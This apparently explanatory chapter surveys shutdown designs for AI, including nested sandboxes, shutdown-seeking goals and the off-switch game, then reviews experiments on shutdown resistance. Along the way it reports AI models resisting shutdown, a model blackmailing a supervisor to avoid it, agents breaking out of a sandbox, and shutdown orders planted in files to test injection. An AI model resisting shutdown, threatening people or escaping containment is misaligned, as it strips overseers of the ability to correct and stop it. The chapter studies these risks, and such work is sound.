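Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, turned the idea into a more detailed design. It uses two sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, one inside the other:

1. Engineers put the AI in the inner sandbox, where it can communicate with people only in a limited way, such as by text message.
2. They make the inner sandbox just strong enough that they would start to worry if the AI got out.
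3. Outside the inner sandbox, they put a shutdown button that is extremely simple, fast and reliable.
4. They enclose all of this in an outer sandbox, which they make as strong as they can.
5. They give the AI the primary goal of shutting itself down with the button, and the secondary objective of helping people if it can't.

An AI that isn't capable enough to leave the inner sandbox helps people, while a more capable one gets out, presses the button and stops. Conitzer compares the arrangement to a safety valve that opens at a certain pressure.

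The AI has to be able to open the inner sandbox with any worrying ability it develops, or it could use that ability from inside. For example, it might never find a flaw in the software but become persuasive enough to get people to act for it in the outside world. The engineers could set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that could reach the web, or talk someone into visiting the page, would have a quick way to the button. The engineers could also add puzzles about what people think and feel, which would open the inner sandbox when solved. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating a real person, so that an AI would solve them before it became dangerously persuasive.

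Conitzer suggests giving the AI the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down. If its goal were only to have the button pressed, it might find a way to press it without shutting down, and then press it thousands of times to be sure. An AI with only the goal of being off might find a more destructive way to turn itself off.

If shutdown has strict priority over helping, the AI would spend all its time trying to escape as long as it had any chance of success. Conitzer expects that designers could make it give up after a short while, and giving shutdown a finite weight would allow this. Suppose shutdown is worth 1,000 points and an hour of helping is worth 1. At first the AI thinks an hour of trying has a 1 in 200 chance of success, which is worth 5 points, so it tries. After many failures it lowers its estimate to 1 in 5,000, which is worth 0.2 points, so it starts helping. Under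 strict priority it would keep trying even if the chance were one in a billion.

Goldstein and Robinson's version can rank shutdown strictly above the main objective because people shut the AI down in return for its work. Helping people is then the AI's best way to get shut down, until it becomes capable enough to find a quicker way.

### Threats, destruction and helpers

As Soares and colleagues warned, an AI that can't reach its shutdown button has a reason to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that is asked for cute animal pictures and produces disturbing ones until people turn it off. They reply that the developers could learn from this and change the AI's environment, for example by responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which cuts the AI's computing power until it is barely running and can't cause more trouble. Doing its task would then be a better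 way for the AI to get what it wants. Conitzer would add that an AI with a dangerous ability to manipulate people should already have escaped the inner sandbox.

These are good replies when the misbehaviour is a disturbing picture, but a superintelligence might start with a threat that nobody could risk ignoring. The operators could give in, and an AI that only wanted to be off would then demand nothing more. By that point, though, it might have done serious harm to show that it meant the threat. Goldstein and Robinson accept that designing a suitable environment for a superintelligence may be impossible, although they think the impossibility would be hard to prove.

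The AI might also do harm to make its shutdown more certain. If pressing the button works with probability 0.999999, and first disabling everyone who might interfere raises this to 0.9999999, an AI that gives shutdown strict priority would choose to attack. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the AI would have to attack before it shut down, which would give people a chance to stop it. If people had a 10% chance of stopping it and then keeping it switched on, pressing the button straight away would make shutdown more likely. This reply becomes less convincing as the AI becomes harder to stop.

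They also mention an AI that regards every copy of itself, and every similar system, as part of itself. Such an AI might try to destroy the world to make sure that all of them were permanently off. Conitzer's design makes the button much easier to reach than anything outside, and he would combine it with methods that train an AI to limit its side effects.

The AI might build helpers before it presses the button, perhaps to check that the shutdown has worked. Goldstein and Robinson argue that an AI building a helper faces the same problem as people building an AI, since the helper might learn the wrong goal. They expect the AI to choose a safe design, probably another shutdown-seeking one. But an AI that cares only about its own shutdown has little reason to mind what a helper does afterwards. A wider definition of shutdown therefore seems necessary, and designers could use Carey and Everitt's,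 which requires all subagents to stop as well. Each helper would then be an obstacle to the AI's goal.

Conitzer raises the stranger possibility that the AI delays its own shutdown to help other AIs shut down. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, so an AI that helps the others should expect them to help it. He suggests that a goal of shutting down without help from other AIs might prevent this.

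### Restarts and training

A shutdown stops the AI from doing useful work, so the operators may simply strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI. Each time they do this, the AI has to become more capable before it can reach the button. Eventually it may get past the outer sandbox or develop a dangerous ability that nobody thought of. Conitzer accepts a restart if the operators have studied what happened and have good reason to think it is safe to proceed. He has no technical way to enforce this, and notes that any method that relies on shutting down a worrying AI has the same weakness.

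Companies sometimes patch a system and restore it quickly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic withdrew two of its models on June 12, 2026, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked this method, and by July 1 it had restored access in stages. Operators of a shutdown-seeking AI would find it harder to decide whether to restore the system, because they would have to judge whether they had found the danger or only one sign of it.

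Training might also produce a goal the developers didn't intend. Goldstein and Robinson worry that an AI might learn to value the button itself, and disconnect it so that it could keep pressing it. It might also learn to value shutting down as many times as possible. Conitzer gives the example of an AI that earlier training has taught to complete every objective it receives. It might delay its shutdown until it had also achieved the secondary objective, possibly by making major changes to the world.

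*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a small error in the reward can have this kind of effect. In its example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant state to reach a rewarding one, then wait a long time before repeating the cycle. Suppose the goal is worth 20, the state before it is worth −1, and a full cycle takes 100 steps. The agent should keep cycling, which earns an average of 0.19 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the state before the goal a value of 1, staying there earns 1 per step, while cycling earns only 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

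A shutdown-seeking AI could make a similar mistake. If trainers rewarded it for leaving the inner sandbox as well as for pressing the button, it might learn to value being outside and never press the button. It would then be running outside the inner sandbox with the abilities the tripwire was meant to detect.

Even if training succeeds, the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since removing the goal would make it less likely to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson accept this. They want an AI that people can safely turn off, and don't require it to be corrigible in every way.

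### What a proof would have to assume

Conitzer describes an AI by a list of its capabilities, with a level for each. His informal theorem says that people will never create an AI with a dangerous list, c, if for every such list there is another, a, that is lower in every capability and meets four conditions:

- An AI with the capabilities in a, or any higher ones, can get out of the inner sandbox.
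- Developers will at some point try an AI with capabilities b, between a and c, and finish evaluating it before they try a more powerful one.
- That AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
- The developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody created a dangerous AI with capabilities c. Developers would already have tried one with capabilities b, which would have shut itself down, and they would have stopped there. So nobody could have created the AI with capabilities c.

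Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at scores of 80 for hacking and 70 for persuasion, but can leave the inner sandbox at 50 and 40. If developers test a model that scores 60 and 55, it presses the button, which warns them. But if their models jump from 45 and 35 to 85 and 75, they get no warning, and the second condition fails.

The first condition requires engineers to know which abilities are enough to escape. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out onto the internet. Perez reports that 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had overestimated how secure its sandbox was. The incident doesn't test Conitzer's design, because these agents had no goal of shutting down. If they had been successfully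 trained to seek shutdown, they could have used their internet access to visit the web page that led to the button.

Conitzer says his assumptions are strong, and that he lists them to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. He sees the scheme as an addition to other safety methods. It could help even if the engineers overlooked a dangerous ability, because the AI might first develop an ability they had listed and shut itself down before the overlooked one appeared.

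## Making the AI uncertain about what it should want

An AI that ranks shutdown above everything else will try to shut down whether or not that helps anyone. Stuart Russell has proposed a machine that would instead let people stop it because it would take their wish to do so as evidence that it was doing something wrong. His proposal rests on three principles, which Benavoli and colleagues restate. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them.

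Unlike the gardener, which took the goal its designers wrote as final, Russell's machine would treat any such goal as a guess about what people want. If somebody reached for the off switch, the guess would probably be wrong, so stopping would serve the machine's own objective. Lightning could also turn the machine off, but a strike carries no information about what people want, so the machine would still have a reason to shelter from storms.

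### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a simple model. Russell was one of them. A robot has thought of something to do and has three choices:

- Act at once, bypassing the person. Disabling the off-switch is one way to do this.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, by telling the person what it plans and waiting. The person then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

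The robot wants whatever is best for the person but doesn't know how much the action is worth to them. The person can tell whether the action is good, although they couldn't write down a formula for what they want.

In an invented example, the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If the person always judges correctly, the choices are worth:

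Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch off: 0

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action when it is bad and allows it when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person, the robot's gain from deferring, compared with its next best choice, is

min{P(good) × average benefit if good, P(bad) × average harm if bad}.

In the example these two quantities are 6 and 8, so the gain is 6. Neither quantity can be negative, so the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be good or bad. It also has no reason to switch itself off, unlike the agents that valued shutdown too highly.

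### Confidence and human error

Now let the robot be 99% sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9. The robot still defers, but it gains only 0.2. If the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.99 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.88.

The robot therefore bypasses the person.

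| Robot's confidence | Person's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 20% | 9.7 | 0 | 7.88 |

If the person errs 20% of the time, the robot defers only while its confidence that the action is good is between about 33% and 89%. It switches itself off when its confidence is lower and acts without asking when it is higher. At 99% confidence, it would defer only to someone who erred less than about 2% of the time. The robot therefore keeps deferring only while it is uncertain enough about the action and trusts the person enough.

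A robot that gave more weight to the possible harm would defer more often. If the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −20, the robot with 99% confidence would have an expected value of −0.1 from acting and 5.92 from deferring to the same fallible person. This is encouraging because a safe mode is meant for catastrophes. But the robot has to recognise how bad the outcome would be for people, and it may not if it has misunderstood what they want.

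People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by making the chance that a person allows an action worth U equal to 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. They then assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from deferring becomes

σ² × R − |μ| × P(correction).

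R is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's choice depends on the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, and the robot has less reason to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

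Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it does the most good when its uncertainty about what it should want matches the evidence. A robot more uncertain than that is worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

### A person's judgement as the trigger

In the off-switch game, a person's judgement triggers the fallback, but the robot decides how far to rely on that judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off-switch.

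A superintelligence might think of its operators in much the same way. It would often know things they didn't, so an operator who judged well from the information they had could still look mistaken to it, and sometimes it would be right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Smitha Milli, Russell and others showing that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally. Designers who want the most helpful agent therefore have a reason to build one that sometimes overrules people.

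People can also seem less reliable than they are. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who can't rank the answers still has to pick one, and might pick the other next time. A robot that learns from these choices will treat the reversal as an error and have less reason to defer to people. They recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable.

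### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a little human error can make a confident robot stop deferring. He adapts an example of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking is worth 40 on average. Deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that the booking is good for her, and in those cases it is worth 45 on average.

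If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 once the error rate ε is more than about 1.2%, and Rob then books without asking. Errors might occur because Rob mishears Alice, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. If Rob were even more confident about the hotel, a smaller error rate would have the same effect.

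Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if it didn't have to obey. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, but hearing the answer and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deferring to receiving free information, which never makes a decision worse on average. Neth's example shows that the comparison fails when the information can be misleading. Neth calls it "cold comfort" that an agent can want to listen to us and then ignore us.

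He also doubts that every agent would want the information. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of free information assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to look at evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating also takes so much computation that a real machine could at best approximate it. An agent that knows it might update badly can have good reason to refuse free information.

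Russell's approach is attractive because nobody knows how to write down the right objective. Neth's most damaging point is that if the agent's willingness to defer depends on its prior (the probabilities it starts with), designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth accepts that an agent might defer in almost every case, but argues that a single failure could be irreversible and that misleading signals are common enough to make failures a substantial risk.

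In work from 2026, researchers accept some of these limits. *The Veto Variable* says that an agent defers to people if its uncertainty is calibrated and it treats their decisions as good evidence, and that it has less reason to defer if either condition weakens. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that even a harmless-looking prior can leave people unable to correct a robot, and offer a partial remedy.

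In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. The robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the person wants an L and a 30% chance that they want the other shape. Once there are two blocks in a stack, somebody building an L could put the next one on top or at the side, while the other shape requires it at the side. The person wants the other shape and puts the block at the side. The robot assumes they would choose at random between moves that were equally good for building, so it raises the probability of the other shape to

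2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3) ≈ 46%.

It still considers the L more likely and completes it. Nothing the person could have done with that block would have stopped it.

As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume people choose their moves partly to inform it. Somebody who wanted an L would have put the block on top, where it couldn't be misread, so the robot can conclude from a block at the side that the person wants the other shape. They prove that this works for any prior in games where one move can settle which goal the person has. This helps with Neth's point about the prior in those games, but it doesn't restore a general guarantee.

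### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI object that the AI would do even better by learning what it could from people and then acting without them. They call this the problem of fully updated deference, which the LessWrong article *updated deference* explains. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a simple example and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley.

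The AI in the example thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off-switch. The AI concludes that people want one of the other two, with equal probability. To put numbers on this, say that it would score 100 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and that people left to themselves would score 60. Its options are then worth:

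- Guess which goal is right: 50
- Make half of each: 50
- Let the programmer switch it off: 60
- Stay on, find out which goal is right, then pursue it: 95, if the delay loses 5 points

The last option makes the AI resist being switched off, which it would otherwise allow. It resists even before it has learned the answer, because it can foresee that it will learn it.

If one of the AI's three theories is correct, its resistance does people no harm, since they get 95 instead of 60. But people don't want the world filled with paperclips or staples of any colour. If the AI asked for their favourite colour and they said red, it would make red paperclips. It can learn nothing from their protests except which item on its list to choose, so once it has chosen, it is confidently wrong and has no further reason to defer. It would also resist any attempt to correct its method of learning, because a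 different method would lead to fewer red paperclips.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that giving the AI uncertainty it could never resolve wouldn't help, because an agent that can't learn any more about its objective behaves exactly as if its objective were the average of the remaining possibilities. They also acknowledge that an AI with other ways to learn what people want might disable its off switch, learn in those ways and then decide what to do.

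### Russell's replies

Russell thought that MIRI had misunderstood the proposal. The AI ends up certain of a terrible goal only because its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. With a weak prior, which spreads probability widely, the AI would narrow down the possibilities gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime. Staying switched on to learn is also an action. Nobody has a reason to object if it is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might do harm, perhaps by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI has the usual reason to ask first.

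Yudkowsky answered that the AI would stop learning when it no longer expected useful evidence, which could happen long before it was certain. It would then pursue the average of the goals it still considered possible. He expects this average to be far from what people value under any learning rule they now know how to write.

Russell also argued that the learned goal needn't be perfect, because people who got 99.9% of the value of a perfect AI would probably still be much better off than without its help. That is true, but a small loss of value is different from a small mistake in the learning rule, which could cause a much larger loss. The gardener's designers would lose the whole crop after leaving out only the condition that the strawberries should be edible.

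Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a rule for learning human values is easier to write than the values themselves. Russell compares it to writing a program that finds square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. They also agree that an AI with the right rule could be left to work on its own. However, Yudkowsky points out that if the programmers had missed a line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it. This is a serious objection to using the proposal as a safe mode, because people need a safe mode most when they have made a mistake like that.

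*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a programming mistake that makes a robot ignore an instruction to shut down. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to people, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. The robot doesn't know θ but can learn about it from people's instructions. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the action at 2 or 54, so nothing it learns about θ gives it a reason to shut down, and it ignores the instruction to do so. A sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which gives people an expected loss of 2.5 points, more than the 2 points they could gain from the robot at its best.

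Programming the robot to obey every shutdown instruction solves the problem in this example, but when Carey adds a route around the place where the button works, the faulty robot takes it. He concludes that designers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The robot must have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Designers therefore still have to make shutdown take priority and persist, even if the AI learns its objective from people. Carey and Everitt later proved that such an AI is shutdown aligned under certain conditions, one of which is that it knows everything the person has observed.

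### Whether anyone could build it

Most current AI systems don't contain an explicit set of possible objectives with a probability for each. The 2022 blog post argues that nobody knows how to put such a set into a network trained in the usual way. Russell replied that this applies only to deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with parts that people can program directly. Benavoli and colleagues likewise think designers will have to replace models that make a single prediction with models that represent their uncertainty about what people want.

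*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an AI that learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. The off-switch game is a special case of the paper's model. But this AI asks because of the rewards it has learned to expect, not because it is uncertain about its objective, so a person's decision to stop it doesn't have to change its view of what it should want.

### The protests from the kitchen

The gardener with the flamethrower would treat its makers' protests only as information about who might try to stop it, because the protests don't change its score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot has no reason to defer to a person if it treats them as an ordinary part of the environment that allows the action with some fixed probability. Using the flamethrower is worth 48 points to the gardener. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that people will allow this, and that they will otherwise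 switch the gardener off, waiting for their decision is worth only 4.8 points.

A gardener built on Russell's principles would try to do what the people in the kitchen wanted, but it would be uncertain what that was. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to the theory that they only want the strawberries off their plants, and 10% to the theory that they want strawberries to eat. Using the flamethrower is worth 48 to them under the first theory and −20 under the second, so its expected value is 41.2. Picking by hand is worth 37 under either theory, so the gardener uses the flamethrower.

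Then it hears shouting. It believes that people who only wanted the plants stripped would shout 5% of the time, and people who wanted to eat the strawberries would shout 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they only want the plants stripped falls to

(0.9 × 0.05)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

The flamethrower is now worth about 1.9, so the gardener picks by hand. Loosemore expected any superintelligence to respond to protests this way. This gardener does so because its designers gave it an objective it could learn about from the protests.

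The designers could still get the details wrong. If the gardener believed that people shout at flamethrowers regardless of what they want from the garden, the shouting would not change its probabilities, and it would burn the plants. It would also burn them if its prior gave zero probability to people wanting to eat the strawberries, since no amount of shouting could raise that probability.

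## What shutdown tests on current models show

The designs above exist only as mathematics, apart from a few small experiments. The AI systems people use are mostly language models, which developers train to follow instructions and to finish tasks. Since 2025, researchers have been testing what these models do when they are told to shut down partway through a task.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths quiz

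The best-known test comes from *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), a paper from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents. Thorstad summarises the test's design and main figures. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

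According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had instructions to complete a task and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Like the mathematical weights and rankings described earlier, that wording is meant to give the fallback priority.

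### A survival drive or an unclear instruction

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out why models behave this way. They rebuilt the maths quiz, ran it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and changed the instructions one step at a time. Each figure in the table comes from 1,000 runs.

| What the instructions said | How often Gemini complied |
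|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, so the 93% of runs that failed were not all sabotage. In many of them, Gemini tried to hand in its answers early or save them. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress.

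The instruction that achieved 100% made two changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It ranked the shutdown first, and it told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes interpreted accepting a shutdown as doing nothing. The same wording also worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

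Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a desire to survive. They also found that in 33% of the runs where Gemini had no advance warning and failed to comply, its reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, it failed less often, but its reasoning considered this possibility in 89% of the failures.

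A reader objected that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous, since a student told to take a quiz and to let anyone who asks take their pen wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers answered that an escape room was a better comparison. A player who finds the key to the next door, and hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game, will probably assume the announcement is part of the game.

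### Palisade's explanation

Palisade Research attributes the behaviour to incomplete tasks in the title of its paper, and doesn't claim that the models wanted to survive. Its *Help keep AI under human control* suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results fit this explanation well, since every model complied once it had finished its task.

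The two groups got different results from clearer instructions. Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't always eliminate it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the quiz, it worked less well than the wording they had written. In February 2026, Palisade reported that an explicit instruction to allow shutdown also made resistance rarer in simulated trials with a robot, but didn't eliminate it.

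The coffee robot in the instrumental argument also avoids shutdown to finish its task. One commenter therefore thought "ambiguity" was the wrong word for what Rajamanoharan and Nanda had found. In the commenter's view, the models took into account that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but gave explicit instructions more weight. The commenter added that developers might patch each unwanted behaviour with another instruction, but couldn't list every harmful action that happened to be useful. For example, an order to allow shutdown wouldn't stop a model from reporting its user to the government.

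One of the researchers replied that it matters a great deal where a goal comes from. If a model pursues only the goal in its instructions, people can add limits in ordinary language and say that the limits come first. This is harder if training has given the model a goal of its own that persists across conversations.

The reply is stronger for a safe mode than for harmful behaviour in general, because a safe mode requires only one instruction to take priority over everything else. But that instruction must also stop the AI from misleading its operators before shutdown and from leaving subagents running afterwards, and the quiz did not test for either behaviour.

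### Thorstad's doubts about the evidence

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this tells us much about whether a future AI would resist when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons:

- Nothing in the quiz could cause a catastrophe, or even significant harm.
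- It was one study of one task.
- Most of the trouble came from Grok 4, one model out of thirteen, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks.
- Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the resistance with clearer instructions.

A model might well behave differently if it thought lives were at stake. Nobody can test this with a real catastrophe, so the evidence will always be indirect. Palisade's robot trials and a much larger study, described below, have weakened the objection that the evidence comes from a single task.

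The point about Grok 4 holds only for runs where the models were told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted, at rates close to Grok 4's. Thorstad advises making shutdown requests clear and explaining the reasons for them. Operators should follow this advice, but a safe mode also has to work when someone types the request in a hurry and words it badly.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 invented emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. As Thorstad recounts, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to a passage that a reader quoted to Rajamanoharan and Nanda, most of the models in the study still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the only threat was replacement. Lynch and colleagues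 thought the models might have done so partly because they were suspicious of such an artificial setup.

### Shutdown requests during ordinary programming work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) set out to correct several weaknesses in the earlier tests. Those tests used a handful of invented scenarios, so their results may not generalise to other kinds of work. Once published, the scenarios can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise them. A model that receives an unexpected order to stop also can't tell whether it comes from its operator or from an attacker who has slipped text into its input, so a model that carries on may be resisting shutdown or sensibly ignoring a forgery.

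Their method turns a record of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test:

1. The researchers record an agent working on a task, or take an existing recording.
2. They cut the record at some point and keep everything before it.
3. They insert a request to shut down and give the result to the model they want to test, as though it had done the work itself.
4. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. If it asks for the check, it learns whether the request came from its trusted operator and then responds again.

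Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance. A controller blocks any commands the model tries to run, so the tests measure what it attempts to do next.

Biyani and colleagues, who include Thornley, tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (hard command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and AI coding assistants). They worded the shutdown request in six ways, ranging from a simple order to stop to a notice that the model had used 95% of its text budget. They inserted each version at ten points, for a total of 63,000 planned tests. The table shows how often each model failed to comply.

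| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are far below the 88% to 95% in the maths quiz, and Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that resisted shutdown most in Palisade's tests, did very well. But the tests differ too much to show how far the models have improved. In the quiz, a model could interfere with the shutdown before it happened, whereas in ShutdownMod it can only respond to a request that has already arrived.

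The wording of the request greatly affected whether some models complied. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain orders to stop in the SWE-chat sessions but only 1.0% of messages saying that the task had been cancelled. On Terminal-Bench, it failed to comply with 27.5% of requests that cited an emergency elsewhere in the company. The timing of the request also mattered, but its effect varied by model. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% for requests near the start of the record to 6.1% for those near the end, while Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%.

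The table leaves out replies that neither stopped nor did any work, such as empty or garbled ones. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 never tried to carry on, but it registered a proper stop only 93.9% of the time. DeepSeek registered one 71.5% of the time. An operator who needs the agent to stop can't treat a garbled reply as success, even though it isn't resistance.

### Reasons the models gave

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the non-compliant replies by the reason they gave. On Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious in 38.6% of these replies. Most of those came from Qwen, and the model had used the signature check in only a few of them, though it could have shown whether the request was genuine. In the SWE-chat sessions, the model put the task first in 25.8% of non-compliant replies. Kimi treated a notice about its budget as a deadline and wrote, "I need to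 quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Another 18.5% of the SWE-chat replies accepted the shutdown in words but selected the command to postpone it, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. On SWE-bench, just over half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. A stated reason may not be the real one, and Biyani and colleagues don't treat it as evidence of what motivated the model.

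Doubt about the sender can't explain all of the non-compliance. In 60.8% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies, the model had already asked for a signature check and learned that the request was genuine. These replies made up about 0.8% of all SWE-chat tests. In one case, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown, then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

### Genuine requests and planted ones

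The researchers first ran the tests on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench without a signature check, so the shutdown request arrived as plain text. They also hid a shutdown order in files and query results that the agent read. An agent should ignore such an order because anyone able to edit a file could have written it. The Terminal-Bench results show how hard it was to get an agent to obey the request and also ignore the hidden order.

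| Model | Failed to comply with a direct request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Most models that stopped readily for their operators also stopped readily for a line of text in a file. If anybody can forge a safe mode's trigger, attackers can switch the system off whenever they like, and the operators may respond by making it harder to stop. But a system that is too suspicious may dismiss the real order as a fake. The same caution may explain both Fable 5's 23.0% and its single stop for a planted request.

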